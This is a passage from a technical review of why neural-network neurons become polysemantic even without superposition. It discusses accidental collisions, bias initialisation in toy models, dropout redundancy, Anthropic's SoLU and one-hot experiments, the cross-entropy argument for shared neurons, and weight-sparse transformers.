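The expected number of shared neurons follows from the same reasoning as the birthday problem, with neurons in place of days. Any two features have a probability of $1/m$ of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, and in half of the collisions the signs differ, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

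$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\times\frac{1}{m}\times\frac{1}{2}\;\approx\;\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features and about eight collisions, of which about four should last. With 256 neurons, the formula gives about 64 lasting collisions, a quarter of the number of neurons. This second estimate is cruder because the formula counts pairs, and several features may land on one neuron. A feature that loses its neuron in a same-sign collision may also collide again on another neuron.

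The experiments in *Incidental polysemanticity* used 256 features and varied the number of neurons, $m$, from 256 to 4,096. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to $1/m$, as predicted, and the predicted factor of ¼ was fairly accurate. With 4,096 neurons, the layer has 16 dimensions per feature, so it is far from superposition, yet a few of the roughly 250 neurons that the network uses still represent two features.

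As the layer widens, superposition disappears once there are as many neurons ($m$) as features ($n$), but the expected number of collisions falls below one only when $m$ is of the order of $n^2$, or tens of thousands of neurons for 256 features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), a theoretical paper on sparse autoencoders, also arrives at $n^2$. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The paper proves that if the autoencoder has at least $n^2$ neurons, its random starting weights will very probably give every feature a neuron that focuses on it alone. Fewer neurons might also be enough.

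*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests a remedy that needs less compute: duplicate a shared neuron, divide the outgoing weights between the copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and resume training. The copies might then drift apart until each represents one of the features. The paper did not test this, and it left open whether anyone can tell from a trained network which neurons became polysemantic by accident, and whether such accidents account for most of the polysemanticity in real networks.

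A commenter on the report pointed out that the result may depend heavily on training with one feature at a time, since an opposed pair of features then never causes an error. If the two features sometimes occurred together, they would cancel, and training would tend to separate them. The commenter expected much less polysemanticity in that case, and possibly none. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in real data, so the winner-take-all process would probably still dominate, but they agreed that somebody should test it.

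The other reason is that an opposed pair needs a neuron whose activation can be negative. If a ReLU followed the hidden layer, one of the two features would leave the neuron at zero and disappear. This form of sharing therefore can't explain neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, since cats and cars both raise its activation. *Incidental polysemanticity* does mention that two features might share a neuron with the same sign if they never occur in the same context and the network can use the context to tell them apart.

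### Networks with similar losses and different neurons

A network can also end up with needlessly mixed neurons when features occur together and the hidden layer has a ReLU. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, gave most of their networks 1,024 neurons for 512 features. Each feature was present with probability 1/64, so an average input contained eight. A fixed random matrix $P$ first compressed the list of feature strengths, $f$, into 64 numbers. The network then had to recover all 512 strengths from those numbers:

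$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(L_1Pf+b),\qquad y=L_2h.$$

Training adjusted the matrices $L_1$ and $L_2$ and the biases $b$ to minimise the squared difference between $y$ and $f$. The input held eight features per dimension, and the hidden layer had two neurons per feature. This design let Jermyn and colleagues vary the number of neurons without changing the features or the compressed input.

To score a neuron, they presented each feature alone at full strength. They divided its largest response by the sum of its responses to all 512 features, and counted the neuron as monosemantic if the result exceeded 0.999. Because the test uses one feature at a time, a neuron that passes might still respond falsely to some combination of other features.

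Networks trained to recover the same features at different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reached nearly the same loss with very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of these responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic, with scores between 0.9 and 0.999. The similar total losses make it unlikely that the networks with monosemantic neurons had learned far fewer features, though they don't prove that every network recovered each feature equally well.

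The two kinds of neuron differed most clearly in their biases, which were moderately negative for the monosemantic neurons and moderately positive for the polysemantic ones. A negative bias removes small false readings, as in the networks of Elhage and colleagues. Here the false readings come from the compressed input, since two random unit vectors in 64 dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.125.

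Jermyn and colleagues then used this to control the outcome. They started the biases at around −1, low enough that no neuron was active. Such a network cannot learn, because small changes to its weights have no effect on its output. They therefore shrank the biases gradually towards zero until neurons became active and the networks could train normally. They switched the shrinking off for the second half of training so that the networks would reach minima of the original loss. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, with similar or slightly lower loss. It also worked when some features were much more common than others and, with some adjustment, for GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU.

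The reason this works is less certain. A neuron that starts out silent probably responds first to the feature that best matches its random initial weights, and training then strengthens that response before others develop. If so, chance still decides which neuron learns which feature, but the negative bias makes a neuron less likely to learn several.

An L1 penalty on the activations had a similar effect. The network with negative starting biases was about as monosemantic as the best network trained with the penalty, and had a lower loss. The penalty changes the training objective, and it reduces performance if it is too strong. The starting biases only change which minimum training finds, so they give better evidence that a network can do the original task equally well with mixed or unmixed neurons.

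Even the most monosemantic networks kept a small group of neurons that responded to many features. These neurons had positive biases, and there were 33, 65 and about 130 of them for inputs of 32, 64 and 128 dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues worked out that together they compute a roughly linear function of the input, which adjusts the network's estimate of how likely it is that a weak feature is present. The size of the group depends on the input dimension, so widening the hidden layer should not remove it. These neurons are polysemantic because of the calculation they perform, like the neurons that multiply two numbers in Chan's example.

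The losses weren't equal for every task. When the network had to output the absolute value of each feature, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses. Negative starting biases were enough only when combined with a high learning rate or a slower reduction of the biases, perhaps because this task takes longer to learn.

### What extra neurons buy

In the recovery task, adding neurons lowered the loss until there were about as many neurons as features. Beyond that point, extra neurons barely improved performance, but the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising. The share of monosemantic neurons was highest at one neuron per feature, though Jermyn and colleagues suspected that longer training would have raised it in the largest networks.

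They also compared networks that started with negative biases with networks that started with biases around zero. The first kind was more monosemantic at most sizes, but the effect on the loss depended on the number of neurons:

| Neurons, for 512 features | Loss of the more monosemantic networks |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

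Jermyn and colleagues took this as tentative support for the capacity explanation, that polysemantic neurons compensate for a shortage of neurons and a network with enough neurons performs better without them. But training networks with enough neurons didn't reliably produce the better solution, and it produced the worse one when the biases started around zero.

The collision estimate fails for these networks. With 512 features and 1,024 neurons, it predicts about 64 neurons that each represent two features, but at the highest learning rate every feature had its own monosemantic or nearly monosemantic neuron. The hidden ReLU rules out opposed pairs, and several features are usually present at once, so sharing a neuron causes errors that training can reduce. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that only networks like the one in *Incidental polysemanticity*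 need $n^2$ neurons.

Wider layers still require more computation. Each neuron in this network has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so going from 512 neurons to 1,024 doubles the weights from about 295,000 to 590,000, with little improvement in the loss. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by removing connections at random before training. Removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that a smaller, fully connected layer performed better for the same amount of computation.

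In these networks, neurons became more polysemantic as features became more common, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained by the time an average input contained 128 active features. Only 64 numbers describe such an input, so the network can only recover its features approximately. In the hidden-ReLU networks of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, neurons became monosemantic when features were common. Making features more common can therefore increase or reduce polysemanticity, depending on whether the input itself is compressed.

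### Redundancy and noise

Noise can lead a network to spread each feature over several neurons even if it has neurons to spare. Dropout, a common source of noise, sets a random fraction of a layer's neurons to zero at each training step. A feature that depends on one neuron is lost whenever dropout zeroes that neuron.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, compared the layers of a network to a noisy communication channel. Let $C$ be the amount of information a layer could carry without noise, and $D$ the fraction of neurons that dropout removes. If the information has no redundancy, each layer loses a fraction $D$ of what remains, and about $C(1-D)^N$ is left after $N$ layers. An error-correcting code restores what each layer loses, so about $C(1-D)$ can pass through any number of layers. With 20 per cent dropout and ten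 layers, 11 per cent of the original capacity survives without redundancy and 80 per cent survives with the error-correcting code.

They then looked for redundancy in trained networks. In a deep network that had to preserve its input under dropout, training prevented the exponential loss of information. They also trained autoencoders with different amounts of dropout on small photographs. With more dropout, a few directions generally accounted for more of the variance in each layer's activations, as expected from a redundant code. Random combinations of neurons also captured more of the variance in the input, which suggests the information was spread more widely.

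None of these measurements counts how many concepts a neuron responds to, and a layer can be redundant without mixing anything. For example, it could store feature A on two neurons and feature B on two others. Mixing makes redundancy cheaper, however. Three neurons can hold A, B and A + B. If one neuron fails, and the next layer knows which one, it can recover both features from the other two. The third neuron is polysemantic, but the layer needs three neurons instead of four. (Dropout doesn't tell the next layer which neuron it removed, so a real network would need more redundancy than this.)

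Without noise, the same three neurons could hold three features, one per neuron. Protecting against a failure reduces the number of features per neuron from 1 to 2/3 but raises the number of polysemantic neurons from zero to one. Mixing can therefore increase even as a layer moves further from superposition.

Superposition did fall in an experiment by Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They trained small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons to decide whether the number of ones among certain input bits was odd or even, with dropout rates from zero to 90 per cent. They estimated the number of effective features in the hidden layer from the activations of a sparse autoencoder. This number fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to 50 per cent, although Marshall and Kirchner's link between dropout and polysemanticity might have suggested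 a rise.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that redundant copies use up capacity, so the network drops its less important features. This fits the capacity analysis of Scherlis and colleagues, in which features compete for a limited number of dimensions. It is also consistent with how a sparse autoencoder represents features, since a feature spread over ten neurons is still one direction in activation space, and an autoencoder that works well would count it once. The number of effective features fell sharply in narrow networks and less in wide ones, as the explanation predicts if wide networks have room for the copies.

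But the networks also became less accurate as dropout increased. Some features may be missing because dropout made the task too hard for the networks to learn them, and that too would affect a wide network less. Bereska and colleagues proposed redundancy as an explanation but did not test it by counting the features on each neuron. Marshall and Kirchner found signs of redundancy in one set of networks, and Bereska and colleagues found fewer effective features in another. Measuring both polysemanticity and superposition in the same networks, at equal accuracy, would be a much stronger test of whether dropout moves them in opposite directions.

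### Consequences for the causal claim

A network with enough neurons for all its features can still have polysemantic neurons, because a shortage of neurons isn't the only cause of polysemanticity. Training may preserve an accidental pairing of features in one neuron, settle at a loss minimum where neurons are polysemantic, or mix features in a way that protects them from noise.

This also limits what researchers can infer from a change in the neurons. Jermyn and colleagues made neurons far more monosemantic by changing the learning rate or the starting biases, without changing the number of neurons or the features to be recovered. Adversarial training changes the inputs and the loss, so it too could lead a network to a different minimum. More monosemantic neurons alone would therefore not show that the network had less superposition. An increase in polysemantic neurons would not show that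 it had more superposition either, because a network that stores fewer features in order to protect each one may have more polysemantic neurons than before.

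## Language models built to keep their activations sparse

Researchers don't know which features a full language model represents, but they can build one whose design discourages spreading features across neurons, and look at what its neurons respond to. Anthropic tried two versions of this. One made many more neurons look interpretable but probably left superposition in place. The other eliminated superposition, but its neurons were still polysemantic.

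### An activation function that makes neurons compete

The neurons of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, sit in its feedforward blocks. These blocks often use GELU, which multiplies each neuron's input $x$ by roughly $\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the input grows. A neuron's output then depends only on its own input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which makes each neuron's output depend on the whole layer:

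$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The fractions add up to 1 across the layer, so one neuron can only get a larger share if others get less. Suppose four neurons have inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^1$ about 2.7, the four exponentials sum to about 114.6, and the fractions are 0.476 for the strong neurons and 0.024 for the weak ones. Multiplying each input by its fraction gives outputs of about 1.91, 0.02, 1.91 and 0.02. The strong neurons' inputs are 4 times as large as the weak ones', but their outputs are about 80 times as large.

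The same competition weakens features that are spread over several neurons. The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU turns them into (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The feature on a single neuron keeps 95 per cent of its strength, while the one spread over four keeps 25 per cent. A layer in superposition has to spread at least some of its features over several neurons to tell them apart, so Elhage and colleagues expected SoLU to discourage superposition and push features onto their own neurons.

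But like the L1 penalty in the toy networks, SoLU favours features aligned with single neurons whether or not there is any superposition. A SoLU model could therefore have more monosemantic neurons than an ordinary one simply because its features line up better with single neurons, even if it represents as many features per dimension.

### What it did to the loss

In preliminary experiments, SoLU by itself seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but a SoLU model generally performed only as well as an ordinary model 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The loss in performance was greater for larger models.

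Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU. This standard step subtracts the layer's mean activation from every activation, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each neuron. They added it because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier.

They then trained pairs of models, with and without the change, from 1 layer up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Each SoLU model now performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. In most cases, the two models' losses differed by about 0.01 nats (the unit of a loss calculated with natural logarithms), out of a total loss of 1.6 to 3. On standard tests, the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia, with no overall trend. The extra calculation slowed training by less than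 1 per cent.

The models performed equally well but represented text differently. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes joining the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another through a trained linear map. Feeding the output of a SoLU model's early layers into a GELU model damaged performance more than the reverse, at every layer tried. This difference is hard to detect with standard performance tests. It doesn't show how many features each model held or how many each neuron responded to.

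### How people rated the neurons

Three members of the Anthropic team rated the interpretability of neurons from models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They rated 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart, in random order and without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, the rater spent one or two minutes looking at about 20 passages with the neuron's activations highlighted. The rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations.

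In the models with up to 40 layers, the raters judged about 35 per cent of the ordinary neurons and about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons interpretable. They rated 240 neurons of each kind, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance.

Elhage and colleagues didn't know why the largest model benefited less. They suggested, as one possible reason, that its neurons stood for subtler concepts, which a rater couldn't identify in two minutes. If so, SoLU might have reduced the number of concepts per neuron without making the neurons easier to interpret, and the ratings could not have shown this reduction.

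They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. This model scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so the extra LayerNorm may account for part of the improvement. One rater found a larger effect than the others, judging about 20 per cent of ordinary neurons interpretable instead of about 40 per cent. When the team compared notes, this rater seemed less willing to ignore weak activations.

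The interpretable neurons included some that the team had struggled to find before. In the one-layer model, one neuron fired on base64 text, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Only the final output step follows the feedforward block in that model, so the team could read the neuron's effect directly from its weights. The neuron made random-looking strings of mixed capital and lowercase letters more likely to come next, as expected from a base64 detector. In the early layers of larger models, three separate neurons responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. The team had made almost no progress on the early layers of ordinary models.

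These ratings cover only a neuron's strongest activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this look less likely, especially in networks designed to have clean high activations. People also find themes easily, as with image classifiers. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for neurons. This weakens the case that any particular neuron stands for a concept, but it doesn't explain why SoLU neurons did better than ordinary ones on the same blind test.

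Other researchers have relied on the broader claim that more SoLU neurons represent a single feature. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) gives this as a reason for testing its automatic method of explaining neurons on a SoLU model with six blocks of 3,072 neurons. The ratings support the narrower claim that the strongest activations of more SoLU neurons have a common theme.

### Features that return at small activations

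The LayerNorm that rescued the loss may also have let superposition back in. Every neuron's output in SoLU has the same denominator, so the denominator only changes the overall scale of the layer, which LayerNorm then removes:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}\right) = \mathrm{LN}(x_i\,e^{x_i}).$$

The division that makes the neurons compete therefore has no effect on the rest of the network. It only changes the activations that the Anthropic team examined, which come before the LayerNorm. The exponential still matters because it makes large inputs dominate small ones.

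Suppose, for example, that neuron 1 in a four-neuron layer stands for feature A, and feature B is spread over neurons 2 and 3. The table leaves out LayerNorm's learned scale and shift.

| Features present | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| B only | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
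| A and B | (4, 1, 1, 0) | (3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60) |

When B occurs alone, SoLU shrinks it, but LayerNorm then rescales the result to the same length as for A. This increases the difference between the neurons that carry B and the idle fourth neuron from 0.37 to 2. When A is also present, the difference after LayerNorm is only 0.03, so B almost disappears.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that SoLU models may hold two tiers of features in this way. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the rest have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active. If neuron 2 had its own feature that activated it as strongly as A activates neuron 1, B would activate neuron 2 only about a tenth as strongly, and a rater who looked only at the neuron's strongest examples would never see those produced by B.

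To check for this, the team collected examples across the whole range of activation, before and after the LayerNorm. After the LayerNorm, neurons that had seemed interpretable responded to many more inputs that didn't fit their apparent meaning, especially at weak activations. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts, and found the same pattern. This check covered only one neuron, and the researcher knew which examples came from after the LayerNorm, but the team thought the effect was too striking to be an artefact.

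SoLU therefore makes some features clearer and others harder to find than they would be in an ordinary model. A researcher who looked only at the SoLU activations might wrongly think they understood the whole layer. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement on balance, because they could understand more features than before.

They also took the recovery of the loss as circumstantial evidence for superposition, reasoning that performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and returned when LayerNorm brought them back. But LayerNorm would help even in a layer without superposition, because it also corrects the loss of scale that SoLU causes. In the earlier example with inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1, SoLU would halve both strong neurons even if each stood for one feature. Without a count of the features in each model, the recovery can't show how much superposition there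 was or whether SoLU had reduced it.

A toy network with known features might show where suppressed features go. Jermyn and colleagues tried SoLU in their toy network, but it behaved so differently from their other activation functions that they stopped without clear results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, suggests from the episode that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition. The review uses this to motivate constraints on the whole network, such as training with sparse weights.

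### One active neuron at a time

Anthropic kept trying to train models without superposition. The team expected this to raise the loss considerably, perhaps too much for practical use, but thought a fully monosemantic model would be very valuable for research. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) explains why they abandoned this approach.

They had tried several times to force activations to be sparse during training. In the most extreme attempt, activations were one-hot, meaning that only one neuron was active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, because a layer in superposition distinguishes features by the combination of neurons they activate. In the hidden-ReLU toy networks, for example, each of ten features had its own pair out of five neurons. If only one neuron can be active at a time, five neurons can distinguish only five cases.

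The neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues found that models often reached a lower loss when one neuron represented several features ambiguously than when it represented one feature clearly and ignored the others. When such a neuron fires, it signals to the next layer that one of its features is present, but not which one. In superposition, by contrast, the network can usually recover the individual features. These ambiguous neurons resemble McGrath's solution for the toy network, where a hidden unit responded equally to two features.

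### Why the loss function favours shared neurons

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or word fragment. Their usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gave that token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and one that gave it a probability of ½ has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Bricken and colleagues illustrated their argument with a model that has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Every input contains exactly one of four features, A, B, C or D. In the simplest reading of the example, the features are equally common and each is always followed by its own token. The model's best prediction divides the probability equally among the tokens that are still possible given whether the neuron fired.

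If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly. On the other three-quarters of inputs, three tokens are equally likely and the loss is ln 3, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens are equally likely on every input, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though the layer has no superposition.

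The advantage of sharing becomes much larger when there are more features. If a neuron fires for $k$ out of $n$ equally common features, the average loss is

$$\frac{k}{n}\ln k+\frac{n-k}{n}\ln(n-k),$$

which is lowest when $k$ is half of $n$. With 1,000 features, a model without the neuron has a loss of 6.908. A neuron that fires for a single feature reduces this only to 6.900, because it is silent on 999 inputs out of 1,000 and its silence rules out only one token. A neuron that fires for 500 features reduces the loss to 6.215. In general, the neuron reduces cross-entropy by exactly the amount of information its firing gives about the next token, and this is greatest when it fires half the time.

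The reason can be seen with two of the 1,000 features, A and B. If a neuron fires for both, the loss is 0.69 nats on each. If it fires only for A, the loss is zero on A but about 6.91 on B, where the model has to spread its probability evenly over 999 tokens. The average over the two is then 3.45, five times the loss when they share the neuron. The loss on the other 998 features hardly changes.

With squared error, by contrast, the average loss is the same whether the neuron fires only for A or for both A and B. Suppose the four-feature model has to output a 1 for the correct token and a 0 for each of the others. Its best guess is again to divide the 1 equally among the possible tokens. If the neuron fires only for A, the squared error is 0 on A. On each of the others, the model outputs ⅓ for three tokens, which gives an error of (⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)² = ⅔, so the average is ¾ × ⅔ = 0.5. If the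 neuron fires for A and B, the error is always (½)² + (½)² = 0.5.

| When the neuron fires | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| For A only | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| For A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The tie holds for any number of equally common features, because guessing among $k$ tokens gives a squared error of $1-1/k$. When a neuron divides $n$ features into two groups, the average error is $1-2/n$ whatever the group sizes. Bricken and colleagues noted that squared error can produce ties like this and can also favour the monosemantic solution. For example, if A occurs on 40 per cent of inputs and the other three features on 20 per cent each, squared error is 0.40 when the neuron fires only for A and 0.47 when it fires for A and B. Cross-entropy is 0.66 either way, because A is now common enough that a neuron firing only for A is just as informative. The argument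 for sharing under cross-entropy therefore applies mainly to rare features, and researchers believe most features in language are rare.

The toy networks described earlier, with 50 neurons and 100 features, support the point that the loss function can determine whether features share neurons. Features shared neurons when training used the fourth power of the error, but not when it used the square. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the same sharing for every other exponent above 2 that was tested (2.5, 3, 6 and 8). High exponents and cross-entropy both produce a large loss when a network ignores a feature. In the case with 1,000 tokens, the cross-entropy loss for an ignored feature is 6.91 nats, and it grows with the number of tokens. The squared error is at most 1 if the model guesses evenly, however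 many tokens there are.

However, those networks shared neurons through superposition, with each feature activating its own combination of five to seven neurons. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output always switched to the second feature. The networks could therefore distinguish the features, which a one-hot layer with shared neurons can't do. The experiment shows that the loss matters, but it doesn't test polysemanticity without superposition.

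### How far the result reaches

The one-hot experiments are the most direct evidence against the claim that removing superposition makes neurons monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues removed superposition to try to get monosemantic neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The toy networks with spare neurons had already shown that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

Their brief account, though, gives no figures for model size, loss or the share of polysemantic neurons, and it doesn't describe how the team judged the neurons. The worked example shows that cross-entropy can favour shared neurons, but not how much of the polysemanticity in the trained models cross-entropy caused.

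Forcing activations to be one-hot also makes the shortage of neurons worse. An ordinary layer with 512 neurons can represent many features at once through different combinations, while a one-hot layer of the same size can distinguish only 512 cases. Any features beyond that have to share a neuron or be ignored. In the four-feature example, a one-hot layer with four neurons could give each feature its own neuron and reach a loss of zero, so any sharing would raise the loss. The result is therefore evidence against removing superposition without fixing the shortage. It leaves open whether neurons would become monosemantic if superposition disappeared because the layer had enough neurons for its features.

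In real text, unlike in the example, several features can occur at once. A token can be in German, inside a quotation and at the end of a sentence. A one-hot layer has to represent all three with one neuron, so it may need neurons for combinations of features or drop some of the features. This could also make neurons look mixed. An ordinary layer would not have this problem, because it can activate a neuron for each feature.

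The example also depends on the neuron being either on or off. If its activation could take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, one for each feature, the output weights and biases could make a different token by far the most likely at each value. The single neuron would then recover all four features with almost no loss. It would still be polysemantic, but the layer would hold four features in one dimension, so superposition would return.

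Whether a shared neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on which features share it. In the example, every feature predicts a different token, so the loss is the same whichever two are paired. In real text, two features that predict similar tokens can share a neuron with little increase in loss, and a person might see the result as one broader concept. In an ordinary one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues found one that responded to several non-English languages. They saw this as a natural use of superposition, because a passage is rarely in two languages at once and the features would seldom interfere. Cross-entropy could also favour such a neuron without superposition, so its mixed responses alone don't show which explanation is right. Another neuron in the same model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send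 to websites) and Korean text, which are much harder to see as a single concept.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic if it was trained with cross-entropy. They turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which they trained with squared error to find features in an already trained model. The same argument could apply to image classifiers, which are also usually trained with cross-entropy. Even if adversarial training removed all superposition, a classifier with fewer neurons than features might still have neurons that respond to several unrelated features.

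## Networks trained with sparse weights, separate experts or penalties on overlap

Bricken and colleagues gave up on changing the network itself, but other researchers have kept trying, by setting most of a model's weights to zero, dividing its layers into separate experts, or penalising correlations between neurons' activations. None of these experiments measured both superposition and the number of concepts per neuron in the same network, so none fully tests whether removing superposition makes neurons monosemantic.

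### Keeping most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every channel (coordinate) of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of these connections. They trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They expected a model with so few connections to be less likely to spread a concept over many channels or neurons.

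Training starts with all the weights in use. After each update, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each point. This limit could push features onto single neurons by itself, as softmax linear units do, so the sparse weights may not be the only cause of the clearer neurons.

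Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of each model that could do it, which they called a circuit. A circuit consists of nodes, which are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each node has a switch that either leaves it alone or freezes it at its average activation. An optimiser adjusts the switches to lower the task loss while keeping as few nodes as possible. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

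At equal task loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and nine connections. But the 16-fold difference is in the number of weights, and that measure favours the sparse model because a dense model has a weight between almost any two nodes that could be connected. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on models trained on simple stories, but counted nodes. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

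Drori also found that a circuit can misrepresent the full model. In one test, the pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate at a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning also changed what some of the remaining nodes responded to. One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit. Drori attributed these problems to the pruning method and drew no conclusion about sparse training itself. Still, a neuron that looks monosemantic in a circuit needs checking in the full model.

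Gao and colleagues checked some nodes on all kinds of training text, and found that some but not all were monosemantic. Their clearest example was a node that was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues didn't count the monosemantic neurons or measure superposition. They suggested that a little superposition among small groups of nodes might always be useful, or that much wider models might eliminate it.

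A forum note by one of the researchers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, argues that sparse weights rule out connections that exist only because features overlap. But its argument that sparse weights lead to simple circuits assumes that the model's neurons and residual channels are its features, so it can't show that each neuron has only one feature.

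In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights, which avoids the problems with circuits. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule for when the weight mattered, for example near words such as "called" and "shouted". To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight there undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 per cent.

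Rules passed reliably for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6 per cent in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5 per cent in the dense counterpart of Drori's model and 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. The sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with similar effects on the loss. Even in the sparse models, though, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no rule that passed reliably. A neuron whose weights each have one clear role could also still be polysemantic, with a separate weight for each meaning.

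Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser raised the loss. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had a lower loss and smaller circuits. But Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The larger models were wider, and adding neurons also made toy networks more monosemantic, so width may explain part of the benefit.

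Removing weights from a finished network takes much less computation than training with sparse weights from the start, but it seems to help less. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from trained image classifiers and then trained them further to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognising each class contained far fewer weights, but only because the whole network did. They used slightly more nodes than the original circuits, which used about 15 per cent of the network's nodes. Important neurons near the output became worse at telling classes apart. Further training alone had the same effect, and removing weights partly reversed it. Zhang's networks kept far more of their weights than OpenAI's sparsest models and had no neurons added, so these results are weak evidence against training with sparse weights from the start.

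### Dividing a layer into experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feedforward block with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects only a few of them to run on each token. Developers use this design because it lets a large model run with little computation per token. It might also reduce superposition, since features in different experts don't interfere.

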